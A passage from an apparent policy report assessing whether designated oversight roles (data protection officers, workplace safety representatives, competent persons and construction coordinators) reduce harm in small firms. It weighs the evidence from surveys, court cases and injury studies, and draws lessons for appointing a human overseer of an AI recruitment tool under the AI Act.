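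People who neglect the role are less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, and 72% of those contacted did not reply. The EDPB's figures on defects are therefore probably too low, except perhaps those on resources, because an officer who wants a bigger budget may understate what they have. The EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024), a press release, calls the results "encouraging" because most respondents reported sufficient means and said that organisations followed the officer's advice quite well, but these are the answers that self-reporting is most likely to inflate.

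Nearly all the questions are about appointment and activity, the first two steps of the chain of effect. The question about following advice is partly about changed practice, but the answers are opinions. No question is about harm to the people whose data the organisations hold.

### When the only qualified person also runs IT

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) set the test for a conflict of interests in *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023). FC, an employee of X-FAB in Germany, chaired the works council, which represents staff. From 2015 he was also data protection officer for several companies in the group. The companies removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority. FC sued to keep the post, and X-FAB argued that the two jobs were incompatible.

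The Court held that an officer may have other duties, unless these would lead them to determine the "objectives and methods" of processing personal data. Somebody who decides why and how the organisation uses data cannot independently review those decisions. National courts must assess each case individually, considering the organisation's structure and not just job titles. The Court left it to the German judges to decide whether chairing the works council was such a duty.

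Matheson's *Two hats, many clashes?*, a law firm's commentary, gives the chief technology officer as a common example of a conflict. In a small firm, someone without that title can have the same conflict. Suppose the recruitment agency needs an officer and only its office manager knows the subject. She also runs IT, so she chose the applicant database, decides who can open it and sets how long the backups last. As officer, she would be reviewing her own decisions about methods.

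Her colleagues are not obviously better placed. The employee who handles personnel probably decides what the firm records about its own staff, and the owner decides what the firm uses data for. A junior recruiter who decides none of this would pass the Court's test, but is unlikely to have the expert knowledge that Article 37 requires or the confidence to tell the owner that something is unlawful.

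The agency could instead have the office manager propose access rights and retention periods, with reasons, and have the owner decide them. She would then be advising, as Article 39 intends. This is easy to put in writing, but if the owner signs whatever she proposes, she is still deciding, and a court that looked at how the agency worked in practice might reach that conclusion. Alternatively, the agency can hire an external officer.

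Authorities enforce these rules. Mondaq's *DPOs can wear many hats but not all* describes how Norway's authority imposed a fine of 4 million kroner for a conflict of interests, on reasoning close to the Court's. Italy's authority issued 11 decisions against public bodies in 2021 and 2022 over officers' conflicts of interests, failures to appoint an officer and unpublished contact details. Poland's authority ordered a housing cooperative to appoint an officer, so enforcement is not limited to large companies.

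The conflict test also complicates making the data protection officer the AI overseer, an arrangement that will tempt small firms. In *EDPB coordinated enforcement sheds light on DPO compliance*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), one expert calls the officer a natural candidate for duties under the AI Act but sees possible conflicts of interest. An overseer under Article 26 needs the authority to override the agency's ranking tool or switch it off. Correcting a single ranking seems less of a problem, but if she also decides which applicant data the tool may use, she is choosing a method of processing that she would have to review as data protection officer. An overseer's authority can therefore disqualify her as data protection officer, because that role depends on staying out of decisions.

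### Where the protection ends

The GDPR's ban on dismissal does not guarantee that an officer keeps the post. In the X-FAB case, the Court allowed countries to add stronger protection, as Germany does by permitting removal only for just cause, even when the reason has nothing to do with the officer's work. But national law may not keep in place an officer who lacks the qualifications, fails to perform the tasks or has a conflict of interests. Germany's extra protection applies only where the appointment is compulsory, so it does not cover an officer whom a small firm appoints voluntarily.

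A September 2026 judgment by Munich's regional labour court shows what an employer may demand of its data protection officer. The lawyer Albrecht (2026) published long extracts in *LAG München*. For years, a company's officer had met the finance director every month and sent management a one-page summary about once a quarter. These reports stopped after a reorganisation in autumn 2023 that she opposed. In August 2024 the managing director asked her to report whether and how she was doing the job. She replied that an officer decides independently how to document and report her work, and that she could not share her case file because it contained confidential enquiries.

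The court rejected this defence. Nobody had asked her for confidential information, and she could have reported in any form she liked, but she gave no account of her work at all. The judges held that, under the GDPR, reporting directly to top management is a duty as well as a right. They also found that on high-risk projects she had either not advised on the impact assessment or not shown the company her advice in an adequate form. The company could therefore remove her as officer, but it could not dismiss her without notice on the same grounds.

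An employer may therefore check that the officer is working, but may not dictate what the officer concludes. This matters for symbolic appointments, because if nobody could question the officer's work, an idle officer could be as well protected as a diligent one. A one-page quarterly report on what the officer looked at, what they advised and what happened next would be manageable even in a firm of nine people, and it would record any advice the owner ignored.

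Legal protection does not stop quieter forms of pressure. In the EDPB's survey, between 0% and 4% of officers, depending on the country, had faced dismissal or a penalty for doing their job. *Il faut sauver le soldat DPO !* (Rasle, 2023), a collection of French case studies, describes officers who gave up their independence, were isolated or left under pressure, some of them with depression. Rasle chose emblematic cases, so they show how officers lose the role in practice, but not how often. An officer who has stopped raising objections, a form of capture, would report no instructions or penalties in a survey.

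### In-house and external officers

About 70% of the officers in the EDPB's survey were employees of the organisation, and about a third served more than one organisation. A small firm can avoid the conflict of interest that arises when its officer is also the office manager who runs IT by using an external officer, who normally makes none of the firm's decisions about data. The Court of Justice applies the ban on dismissal to employees and contractors alike. But an owner can let a contract run out without giving a reason, so it would be hard to prove that this was a penalty.

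Several authorities worried that external officers take on too many clients. An officer who works 1,600 hours a year and has 40 clients can give each one at most 40 hours, and less after travel and training. An in-house office manager who spends a tenth of her year on the role gives it about 160 hours, though she probably needs longer for each question.

An external officer with fewer clients would have more time for each but less independence. An officer with 40 equal clients gets 2.5% of their income from each and can afford to lose one who dislikes the advice, while an officer with four gets a quarter from each. The EDPB advises organisations to check how many clients an external officer has, which is sensible, but a short list does not guarantee good oversight.

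External officers can also have conflicts of interest. Some law firms act as a client's officer and then defend the same client in data protection court cases. One authority found an officer who served both an organisation and the contractor that processed data for it, although the organisation must by law monitor its contractor. Another authority found a contract that treated the officer as a data processor, a status that normally means following the client's instructions.

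The EDPB's findings give a small firm reasons to be careful with both in-house and external officers. They do not show which kind changes practice more, because the EDPB does not compare the two on time, influence or reporting.

### Do officers reduce harm?

In France, organisations had designated 21,000 data protection officers when the GDPR took effect and 28,810 by 2021, according to the French data protection authority (CNIL, 2024). This 37% growth is evidence only about appointments. Later surveys questioned the officers themselves. CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026), on the profession in the age of AI, surveyed 2,390 of them. Such surveys can describe who officers are and what they do, but they leave out organisations without one.

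Of the studies, CNIL's *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025) comes closest to showing an effect, though a financial one. It concludes that the role is often profitable, particularly for companies that take a positive approach to the GDPR. It is based on a January 2024 survey with 3,625 respondents, and CNIL also conducted interviews, according to PPC Land's *CNIL study reveals economic benefits of Data Protection Officers in companies*.

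The officers were in effect judging the value of their own post, and the survey had no comparison group of companies without an officer. The link with a positive approach may mean that officers achieve more where management backs them, or it may be a selection effect. Either way, it offers little to a small firm that appoints an officer reluctantly. Profit is also a different outcome from harm, since a company can win contracts by having an officer without handling anybody's data more safely.

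Enforcement records give some indication of how the role works in practice. The Dutch authority has cited the officer's position in several fines for unlawful use of data, mostly as an aggravating factor, and the Polish authority fined an organisation partly for not involving its officer. In these cases, having an officer who was sidelined did not prevent the infringement. But authorities see mainly the organisations where something went wrong, so their records don't show how often a well-supported officer prevents an infringement.

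None of these sources compares breaches or complaints in organisations with and without an officer. Such a comparison could easily mislead, because an officer also affects what people notice and report. Suppose 100 firms without an officer suffer 50 data breaches a year and report 10. In 100 similar firms with officers, the officers prevent some breaches and recognise more of the rest, so the firms suffer 40 and report 24. The firms with officers report more than twice as many breaches, although they suffer a fifth fewer. Counts of complaints to the authority could make officers look more effective than they are, because an officer may settle complaints earlier, whether or not the underlying practice changes.

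A better study would observe practice directly instead of relying on people's accounts of their own work. Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and it normally has a month to answer. Researchers could send such requests to small firms with and without an officer and score the replies for speed and completeness. To rule out selection effects, they would still need a sharp legal threshold for when a firm must appoint an officer. The GDPR's "large scale" criterion is too vague, so a national headcount rule is more promising.

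## Worker safety representatives

Whereas an organisation chooses its own data protection officer, the workers at risk elect a colleague as their safety representative, or their trade union appoints someone, to speak for them about hazards at work. In Germany, however, the employer appoints the safety delegates.

Swedish representatives have unusually strong rights. According to OSHwiki, every workplace that regularly employs five or more people must have one. The union with a collective agreement at the workplace chooses the representative, or the staff do if there is no such union. The union can also remove the representative, who speaks for all workers in the union's field, including non-members. The employer must provide a basic 40-hour course and paid time for the role, and the law does not cap that time.

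According to the Swedish Work Environment Authority's *Safety representatives*, a representative who finds a hazard asks the employer to fix it, or to investigate if she does not know the remedy. If that fails, she makes a formal written request with a deadline. If the answer does not satisfy her, she can take the matter to the Authority, which enforces safety law and can issue an injunction or a ban. If a danger threatens workers' lives, she can stop the job herself until the Authority decides.

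When a Swedish safety representative stops work, the stop stands until someone outside the firm has ruled on it. A data protection officer can only advise, and if an AI overseer switches off the recruitment agency's ranking tool, the owner may switch it back on the next morning.

Her mandate would be hard to copy for some uses of AI. Staff could elect a colleague to oversee a system that sets their shifts, because they bear the risk. But the ranking tool mainly puts job applicants at risk, and they have no vote because they do not work at the agency.

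Even in Sweden, employers sometimes influence who becomes a representative. In 2012, 11% of representatives in LO, the confederation of blue-collar unions, said their employer had appointed them, according to *Trade union initiatives to support improved safety and health* (Walters, Frick and Wadsworth, 2018), a study led by a Spanish trade union institute. The study also found that in 2016, 32% felt managers obstructed them and 12% reported harassment. About a third of representatives in small firms could not take enough time for the role.

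Most small firms have no safety representative. At most 40,000 of the 150,000 Swedish workplaces with more than four staff have one of their own, although the law requires it. Sweden's main employers' organisation reports higher figures, 45% of firms with 5 to 10 employees and 73% of those with 11 to 50, but it counts people chosen by managers or work groups and gives no response rate for its survey. In EU-OSHA's surveys of European enterprises, too, smaller workplaces have safety representatives less often.

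### Half the injuries?

The best-known evidence that representation prevents injuries comes from British factories. A 1990 national survey of workplaces with at least 25 employees asked who dealt with health and safety and, for the first time, about injuries. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*, used the answers from 432 private factories. They sorted the factories into eight arrangements, ranging from a safety committee whose employee members were all union appointees to management deciding alone, and adjusted for size, industry, region and workforce make-up.

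One study estimated that workplaces where management decided alone had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees, and that the rate was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee. British officials turned this into a general claim that workplaces with union representatives and committees had "over 50% fewer injuries". *The Union Effect*, a pamphlet from the TUC, Britain's union federation, also cites the study as evidence for union safety committees.

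The results support union representation less strongly than these summaries suggest. Committees with no union appointees had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, almost as good a result. Committees with some union appointees had only 3.4 fewer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If workers' independent choice of representative prevented injuries, the mixed committees should have come between the other two.

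Forty-six factories had a workforce representative but no committee, the arrangement most like a named oversight role. Reilly and colleagues' estimate of its effect was not statistically significant. Officials nevertheless credited such representatives with a 33% cut in injuries when they weighed the costs and benefits of new consultation rules. They also assumed that employers who consulted staff directly, without a representative, would achieve much the same cut.

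The typical factory in the sample had about 270 employees, so the study offers little direct evidence about a firm of nine.

### Why the estimates keep changing

Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to repeat the analysis on a sample of 436 factories rebuilt from the published description, but could not reproduce the main result. They then ran simpler models, which merged every arrangement involving workers into one category, on the 1990 survey and on 288 factories from its 1998 successor.

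| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, management alone | Injuries per 1,000, workers involved | Reduction | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 data, all-union committee | 10.6 | 4.9 | 54% | Yes |
| Nichols and colleagues, same comparison | 5.1 | 4.5 | 12% | No |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1990 data, arrangements merged | 3.4 | 2.9 | 15% | Narrowly not |
| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, arrangements merged | 16.3 | 15.6 | 4% | No |
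| Nichols and colleagues, 1998 data, corrected for two-way causation | 36 | 26 | 28% | Yes |

The 1998 survey defined injuries more broadly, so only the percentages can be compared between the two years. The percentages range from 4% to 54%, but the results of every model favour involving workers.

One cause is the small sample. The original model had 42 variables for 432 factories, so some estimates depended on a handful of cases, and small differences in classifying the factories changed the results a lot. For example, Reilly and colleagues counted 18 factories that made office machinery and estimated 11.3 injuries per 1,000 for them, while Nichols and colleagues counted six and estimated 1.5.

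The other cause is that injuries may lead to representation. Workers in dangerous jobs have more reason to join a union, and at the time of the 1990 survey, British law gave only unionised workplaces the right to call for a safety committee. Dangerous workplaces that choose a representative make the role look less effective than it is, which is the opposite of the bias created when careful firms appoint an overseer.

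Suppose that, without safety representatives, 100 dangerous factories would have 20 injuries per 1,000 workers and 100 safer ones would have 5. Representatives cut injuries by a quarter in any factory that has them, and 80 of the dangerous factories and 20 of the safer ones do. If all the factories are the same size, those with representatives average 12.75 injuries per 1,000 workers and those without average 8. Comparing these averages would make representatives appear to raise injuries by 59%.

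Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this in the last row of the table. They replaced each factory's actual arrangement with the one that its other characteristics predicted, using average pay as an extra predictor. The method works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, which is doubtful because dangerous jobs may pay more to compensate. Both resulting rates are also far above the 16 injuries per 1,000 that manufacturing workplaces reported in the 1998 survey. I would therefore put little weight on the 28%.

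Other teams' analyses of the 1998 survey also conflict. According to Nichols and colleagues, one found more injuries under committees without union appointees than under management alone, the reverse of the 1995 result, and another found that joint arrangements raised the number of reported injuries and illnesses. Nichols and colleagues concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and not all their tests supported even this.

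The same three researchers later reanalysed the 1990 data with better statistical methods. *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, 2007) found that workplaces did better with union input into safety committees, and with representatives, than without them. This supports a milder form of the original claim. But whether the result appears in these few hundred factories depends on the statistical method, so on its own it is weak grounds for a policy.

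### Danger, size and reporting

Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, tried to separate unions' effect on safety from their tendency to organise in dangerous workplaces. He used 1998 data on workplaces of all kinds with ten or more workers, 62% of which had recorded no injuries. A workplace with a recognised union was about eight percentage points more likely to have recorded an injury. Among workplaces with injuries, however, the injury rate was almost a quarter lower where there was a union. Litwin concluded that unions organise in accident-prone workplaces and then make them safer.

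The way injury rates are calculated may explain part of the second finding. One injury is a rate of 10 per 1,000 in a workplace of 100 people, but 1 per 1,000 in a workplace of 1,000. Litwin excluded workplaces without injuries, so larger ones were bound to show lower rates, and unions are more common in large workplaces. He adjusted for size, but treated all workplaces with more than 50 workers as one group.

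Differences in reporting also distort the comparison. Litwin points out that unions set up formal grievance procedures, which make it harder for managers to manipulate injury figures, and that workers report injuries more readily when they feel safe from dismissal. A good representative may therefore raise the recorded injury rate while lowering the real one, just as a good data protection officer may raise the number of reported breaches.

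*Health and Safety Risks in Britain's Workplaces* (Bryson, 2016) uses managers' ratings of risk rather than injury counts. In a 2011 survey, managers at 2,680 workplaces, some with as few as five staff, rated the risks their employees faced from 1 to 10. Ratings were higher where more of the workforce belonged to a union. They were lower where an on-site worker representative dealt with safety than where management consulted employees directly.

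We would expect this pattern if dangerous workplaces attract unions, and if representatives then reduce the danger. We would also expect it if managers who already ran safe workplaces were more willing to deal with a representative. Bryson warns against interpreting the figures as causal and points out that governments could test different arrangements by assigning them at random.

The surveys mostly record whether an arrangement exists, and less about whether anyone listens to the representative. Robinson and Smallman's *Workplace injury and voice* examines this more closely by comparing what managers and union representatives in the same workplaces said in a 2004 survey. Workplaces had fewer injuries where unions took part in safety decisions, and it mattered that both sides described the arrangement the same way. A post that the manager reports but the representative does not looks much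 like a symbolic appointment.

Walters, Nichols and colleagues studied ten cases in chemicals and construction for Britain's safety regulator (*The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, 2005). Representatives were effective when they had strong legal backing, outside inspection, committed managers, competent risk assessment and union support, and when they kept in touch with the workers they represented. Most of the ten cases lacked these conditions. In the chemical industry, the firms with the best-developed representation also managed safety most systematically and had better accident records, so the representatives' contribution cannot be separated from that of management.

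### Sweden's regional representatives

Very small firms rarely meet those conditions. A Swedish inquiry in 1972, with members from both unions and employers' organisations, found that small firms struggled to recruit representatives and that those they did recruit were often too dependent on management to press for costly improvements. The inquiry unanimously proposed extending an older system from building and forestry, in which the representative comes from outside the firm.

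Swedish unions appoint regional safety representatives for workplaces that have at least one union member but no safety committee, mainly firms with fewer than 50 staff. These representatives have the same rights as in-house ones, including the right to stop dangerous work. In effect, each is a shared officer whom the firms neither choose nor pay. The unions pay, and the state refunds about half. Walters, Frick and Wadsworth put the state's share at 110 million kronor and the unions' at 106 million.

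In 2017, 1,676 regional representatives made 56,000 visits. Most were union officers who did the job part time, so together they made up only 311 full-time posts, with about 180 visits per post. The total cost was about 3,900 kronor per visit, although the money also covered training and advice by phone and email. In 1995, about 1,500 representatives made 65,000 visits. Between 1995 and 2017, the number of workplaces they had to cover rose from 180,000 to 280,000, while their working hours hardly changed.

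Regional representatives cover small firms unevenly. In 2017, those from blue-collar unions visited 41% of the small firms they covered at fixed addresses, but only 3% of temporary building sites. White-collar unions reached 3% to 8% of their firms. Even so, most small firms are far more likely to see a regional representative than a labour inspector, who visits at most about once every fifty years.

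On a typical visit, the representative checks the firm's risk assessments and action plans, walks round the premises, talks to the workers and then discusses the problems with the manager, who gets a written note of what needs to change. Most representatives announce their visits, but those in construction often do not because, as one said, "The bad ones would clean up their sites before we arrive". On one building site visit that a researcher observed, the representative immediately had a worker taken off an unsafe scaffold. He then found blocked fire exits and cramped staff facilities, and asked the manager for a written response.

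In the Stockholm district, regional representatives in construction use their power to stop work about twice a week, usually because someone could fall from a height. They nearly always settle the matter with the manager on the spot. Frick, who wrote the Swedish part of the 2018 study, estimates that there are 1,000 to 3,000 such stops a year nationally.

### What the visits achieve

Walters and Frick (1998), in *Worker representation on health and safety in small enterprises*, called the scheme a rare example of an effective preventive strategy for small firms. *Small enterprises in Sweden* (Antonsson, Birgersdotter and Bornberger-Dankvardt, 2002), a review for Sweden's National Institute for Working Life, relies heavily on Walters and Frick's research and reports much of its detail.

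Some of those details show that practice changed. In transport, regional representatives checked 2,250 containers, found more than half defective and stopped the use of 320 that were acutely dangerous. Shop owners said they were glad that somebody who knew the rules could advise them on checkout design or protection against robbery.

Some evidence that safety representatives reduce harm comes from Swedish bakeries. After many serious hand injuries, the representatives and the labour inspectorate ran a joint campaign against badly guarded machines. Sick leave from machine injuries among bakery workers fell from 2,500–3,000 days a year in 1989–92 to 1,500–2,000 in 1993–96. Walters and Frick believed the representatives played a major part, but could not separate their contribution from the inspectors'. Sick leave may also have fallen because bakeries had fewer people at the machines during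 the severe recession of the early 1990s, and there was no comparison group to rule this out.

Walters and Frick could not evaluate the scheme's overall effect on injuries and disease, and nobody has done so since. In 2009 the state's financial management authority proposed that the Work Environment Authority evaluate it, but the government did not take up the idea. The unions, which receive the subsidy, now report each year on visits, training and advice, but not on the scheme's effects.

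Antonsson and colleagues classed the scheme as "successful", which by their definition meant that at least a third of the firms it served improved markedly and another third improved somewhat. They acknowledge in a table note that, for lack of evaluations, this judgement was purely subjective. Frick took part in both the 1998 and 2018 studies, so the two favourable accounts are not independent.

Employers' reactions to the visits are better documented, though mostly by the representatives. In a 2006 survey, LO's regional representatives said employers received 56% of their proposals positively and 37% neutrally. They also said employers had asked for about a quarter of the visits, which suggests that many owners find them useful.

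A proper test would not be difficult to arrange. The representatives cannot reach every firm each year, so the unions could draw lots to decide which firms they visit first, then compare serious accidents at those firms and at firms still waiting for a visit. The study would need roughly 900 firms per group, which the scheme makes enough visits to supply, but it would need far more if serious accidents are rarer than in that example.

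The scheme has been less successful at getting firms to manage risks themselves. Under the law, regional representatives are also supposed to recruit in-house representatives and encourage systematic safety work, but in 1980 they spent half their time on inspections and another tenth checking that firms had kept their promises. Walters and Frick attribute this partly to the representatives being outsiders with little time in each firm to win the trust of its owner and staff. The unions estimated that the job needed one to one and a half days per workplace each year, which would have tripled the cost.

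This limitation would matter more for an AI overseer, because a visitor can see a missing machine guard in a minute but would need months of the agency's records to spot bias in its ranking tool.

The Swedish scheme also depends on strong unions. In the late 1990s, about half the employees in Swedish firms with fewer than ten staff belonged to a union. In Canada and Australia, where few people in small firms belong to a union, safety representatives seldom cover those firms.

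### Cost, access and the unions' replies

Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' organisation, wants to abolish union-appointed safety representatives. It would spend their subsidy on independent advisers for small firms and let each work group elect its own representative. It complains that nobody has shown what the money achieves. Frick replies that the unions' annual reports contain plenty of evidence that the representatives' visits help, but the employers are right that these reports are no substitute for an evaluation. The unions' strongest argument on cost is that they pay about half of it themselves.

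Employers question regional representatives' access to firms, arguing that unions have lost members and no longer speak for many small workplaces. Some firms have set up joint safety committees with staff-elected representatives and object when a regional representative still insists on coming in. The unions regard many of these committees as fakes that management organised to keep them out, but they have to sue the employer to prove it. In 2017 a public inquiry proposed letting regional representatives into firms that have a collective agreement but no union members. By the time of the 2018 study, the government had not introduced a bill because parliament had no majority for it.

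Employers also accuse representatives of using safety visits to recruit members, settle pay disputes and check lists of wages. The unions reply that staff lists are legitimate safety information and that managers often ask about pay. Employers in two service industries disliked visits from representatives who worked for a competitor, but representatives may not reveal what they learn, and a firm can sue them if they do.

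Some complaints about representatives are justified. One representative demanded a railing behind a storage shelf to stop parcels from falling, although the shelf was bolted to the wall. The union had to make him withdraw the demand. Another stopped a job a second time after the Authority had overruled the first stop.

Employers and unions disagree about how common such cases are. Construction employers count about 1,000 disputes a year in roughly 13,000 visits. The unions say they have repeatedly asked for specific cases and rarely receive any, while transport employers say they supplied many and saw no change. Without an independent record of the disputes, an outsider cannot tell who is right.

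The employers' alternative would bring back the problem the 1972 inquiry identified, because a representative elected by colleagues in a firm of nine still depends on the owner for a job. An independent adviser would not depend on the owner in this way, but would need a legal right to enter the firm and stop dangerous work to have the same authority.

### Britain's voluntary version

British law gives workers in small firms much weaker representation. Since 1996, employers without a recognised union have been able to meet their duty to consult by talking to employees individually, without a representative. Walters (1998), in *Employee representation and health and safety*, judged that the new rules offered only very limited support for representation in small firms.

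Unions asked for "roving" representatives on the Swedish model. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw safety policy, responded in the early 2000s with a voluntary pilot aimed at small firms and workplaces without recognised unions. According to *Worker safety advisers are a hit!*, a report in Hazards, a magazine close to the unions, nine worker safety advisers served 88 employers. Nearly 73% of the employers said awareness of health and safety had increased, and a third said communication had improved. The government followed up with a £3 million fund to promote worker involvement.

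These opinions are encouraging, but the employers had agreed to take part and were probably more open to advice than most. Their opinions do not show whether the advisers prevented injuries, and 88 firms would have been far too few to tell.

Between April 2010 and March 2011, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) aimed to train 2,400 representatives from small and medium-sized workplaces without unions. An evaluation that HSE published reported lasting benefits from the courses, including more confident representatives, better cooperation with managers and improved risk assessments. These gains in activity, and perhaps in practice, suggest that training can make a small firm's own representative more effective, even without a union.

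## Competent persons and construction safety coordinators

Safety representatives speak for the workers. EU law also makes employers appoint someone to help them prevent accidents. This duty applies from the first employee, so it covers many more small firms than the rules on safety representatives do. Building sites where several firms work side by side also need a safety coordinator.

### The duty to name a competent person

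*Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1989) is the EU's basic law on safety at work. Article 7 requires every employer to designate one or more workers to carry out prevention work. The employer must give them adequate time and means, and may not put them at a disadvantage for doing this work. If nobody in the firm is competent, the employer must bring in an outside person or service and tell them about the hazards it knows of. Article 11 gives workers or their representatives a say before the employer designates or hires anyone. The AI Act does not give staff a say in who oversees an AI system.

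Regulation 7 of *The Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* implements Article 7 in Britain and uses the term "competent person". Someone is competent if they have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to help the employer comply with safety law. The regulation does not require a certificate. An employer must appoint a competent employee in preference to an outsider. A sole owner or a partner with the necessary skills can do the work without appointing anyone.

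Suppose a joinery workshop has nine staff. The foreman has used saws for twenty years and can tell when a guard is wrong, so he could be the competent person for machinery. He probably cannot measure the wood dust in the air, so the owner would need a consultant for that. The owner may split the role this way but must make sure the two cooperate.

Employers stay liable whoever does the work. Under Article 5 of the Directive, they remain responsible even when they hire outside help. In Britain, regulation 21 prevents an employer from defending a prosecution by blaming the competent person.

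The foreman has legal protection against reprisals, which an AI overseer lacks. But the foreman's job is only to assist the employer, and neither law lets him keep a machine switched off if the owner objects. Article 26 of the AI Act at least requires the AI overseer to have authority.

Article 7 also lets countries decide in which small firms the owner may do the prevention work. Eurofound's *Health and safety at work in SMEs* (2010) lists nine countries that allowed this, including Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, usually after the owner had taken a certified training course. Owners who do this work have all the authority the role needs, but nobody checks them.

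### Compliance in small firms

Small firms have more accidents per worker. In 2004, German firms with fewer than ten workers had 36.1 reportable accidents per 1,000 full-time workers, compared with 21.1 in firms with more than 500, according to the German labour ministry's proceedings, *Conference on the implementation of Article 7 of the Framework Directive 89/391/EEC* (Bundesministerium für Arbeit und Soziales, 2008). Some of the gap may arise because dangerous trades such as building have many small firms.

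The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of the EU occupational safety and health Directives* (2017) rated compliance with the rules on preventive services as good (75% to 89% on its scale). Compliance with the duty to assess risks varied more with size. In 2014, 69% of workplaces with five to nine staff reported assessing risks regularly, compared with 96% of those with more than 250.

The share of workplaces that regularly assess risks has hardly changed. Across all sizes, it was 76% in 2014, 74% in 2019 and 76% in 2024, though the 2014 figure includes Britain. Among workplaces with five to nine staff, it was 70% in 2019, according to EU-OSHA's *ESENER 2019 overview report*. The surveys leave out workplaces with fewer than five staff, where compliance is presumably lower.

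Most firms that do not assess risks see no need to. In 2014, 83% of them said they already knew the hazards and 80% said they had no major problems. Only 22% of the smallest found the procedure too burdensome, a lower share than among the largest. Some firms are surely right that they have no major problems, since a small accountancy office has few hazards. But a firm that has never looked for hazards cannot be confident that it has none, and a competent person is supposed to correct such confidence. In the 2014 survey, 62% of the people who knew most about safety in the smallest workplaces had been trained to manage it, compared with 93% in the largest.

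The Commission could not say whether the Directives had reduced accidents. Accidents at work fell considerably between 2007 and 2012, but the Commission had no comparison group, and the EU had adopted the laws without planning how to collect suitable data. Many countries already had similar rules, and the period included a deep recession, when accident rates tend to fall.

Most of the stakeholders the Commission consulted believed that the Directives worked. They included employers, unions and inspectors, who have long experience of the rules but also helped to shape them, so their opinion is weak evidence of whether the Directives reduced accidents.

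### Bought-in safety services

In 2019, among workplaces that assessed risks, 47% relied mainly on external providers to do the assessments and 42% relied mainly on internal staff. In 2024, EU-OSHA found that 62% of all workplaces used an external provider for some of their safety tasks, and that larger workplaces were more likely to do so. Johansson and colleagues found that small companies in Sweden also use occupational health services less than large ones.

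Countries differ widely in who assesses workplace risks. In Spain, 95% of workplaces said in 2024 that they assessed risks regularly, one of the highest rates in Europe, but only 6% of those relied mainly on their own staff, compared with 84% in Sweden. Consultants do almost all of this work in Spain, so an owner may have a complete risk assessment without having personally looked for hazards.

Relying on a consultant is not necessarily bad. A consultant who has visited a hundred joinery workshops will recognise dangers that a foreman has stopped noticing. But a consultant who visits for a morning will not know that somebody takes the guard off a machine whenever a large order comes in. EU-OSHA believes every workplace should be able to carry out a basic assessment with its own staff, because it assumes that those in charge of the work are best placed to control its risks.

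The surveys do not compare the quality of assessments by consultants and by staff, but they show that some assessments were incomplete. Among workplaces that had identified dangerous chemicals or biological substances on site and carried out assessments, 14% did not cover those substances in them. That figure includes only the omissions that respondents admitted.

Finland shows how a universal duty can produce symbolic appointments. Every Finnish employer, whatever its size, must arrange occupational health care, whose staff are supposed to visit the workplace and assess its risks. The state refunds 60% of the cost of preventive care, up to a limit. Yet a ministry official told the 2007 conference that in many small workplaces the service existed "only on paper", and that the smallest firms had not even received the visits. In workplaces with up to nine staff, the service covered 65% of employees.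 Few owners could expect an inspection, because Finland had only 350 to 400 inspectors for 260,000 workplaces, or roughly one for every 700.

German law set minimum hours for a company doctor and a safety specialist based on a firm's headcount. The rule was designed for larger firms, but in the mid-1990s Germany extended it to small ones. Small firms complained that the hours they were allotted were too few to be practical. Germany then dropped the fixed hours for firms with up to ten staff. Instead, specialists had to support the firm's risk assessment every one, three or five years, depending on how dangerous the work was, and advise on particular occasions in between.

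Firms with up to 50 staff could instead train the owner, who would call in specialists when necessary. A state secretary in the labour ministry told the conference that flexible models had considerably increased small firms' participation, but gave no figures. The reform may have led to fewer but more useful hours in place of ones that were billed but mostly not worked, or it may just have made compliance easier.

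Britain relied on inspectors to catch bad consultants, without prescribing qualifications or running formal quality control. HSE, the safety regulator, reported at the conference that it had prosecuted consultants, one over a poor risk assessment that led to a serious accident at a moulding machine and another for failing to detect asbestos. It had also served a formal notice on a consultant who repeatedly produced inadequate assessments. HSE still judged that most providers gave a valuable service. Inspectors can usually spot bad advice only on a visit, so a small firm that they don't visit has to judge its consultant itself, even though it hired one because it lacked the knowledge.

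Austria's accident insurer set up regional centres that offered free prevention services to firms with fewer than 50 staff. After ten years, the centres covered almost two-thirds of employees in small and medium-sized firms, according to Eurofound. In practice, the centres' staff serve as shared safety officers on a large scale, and they should find it easier to give unwelcome advice because the firms do not pay them. But Eurofound did not report whether accidents fell in the firms that used the centres.

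### Why building sites have coordinators

On a building site, a firm can protect its own workers and still endanger another firm's, for example when roofers drop tiles on electricians below. In 1992 the EU adopted Directive 92/57, which requires the client (whoever commissions the building) or the project supervisor to appoint a safety coordinator wherever more than one contractor will work.

The coordinator's work begins at the design stage, with a safety plan for the site. Once building starts, a coordinator organises cooperation between the contractors and adjusts the plan as the work changes. One person can hold the post throughout, or the client can appoint different people for design and construction. The European Commission noted that some countries go further than the Directive and require minimum qualifications or a signed appointment.

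The coordinator role is a useful precedent for small organisations because many contractors on a site have only a few staff. A plumber with two employees does not appoint the coordinator, but benefits if the coordinator does the job well.

### Sweden's accident figures after 2009

Sweden had applied the Directive since the 1990s, but in 2006 the European Commission criticised it for not making clear who was responsible for coordinating safety during planning and building. Sweden clarified these roles in its regulations in 2009. *A Post-Analysis of the Introduction of the EU Directive 92/57/EEC* (2022), by researchers at Luleå University of Technology, examined what happened to accidents afterwards.

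The researchers counted accidents that employers reported to Sweden's social insurance agency and that led to at least one day's absence from work. The data covered 2009 to 2016 and twelve subtrades of construction and civil engineering, which together had about 191,000 employees in 2016. The researchers calculated accidents per 1,000 employees and fitted a straight trend line for each subtrade.

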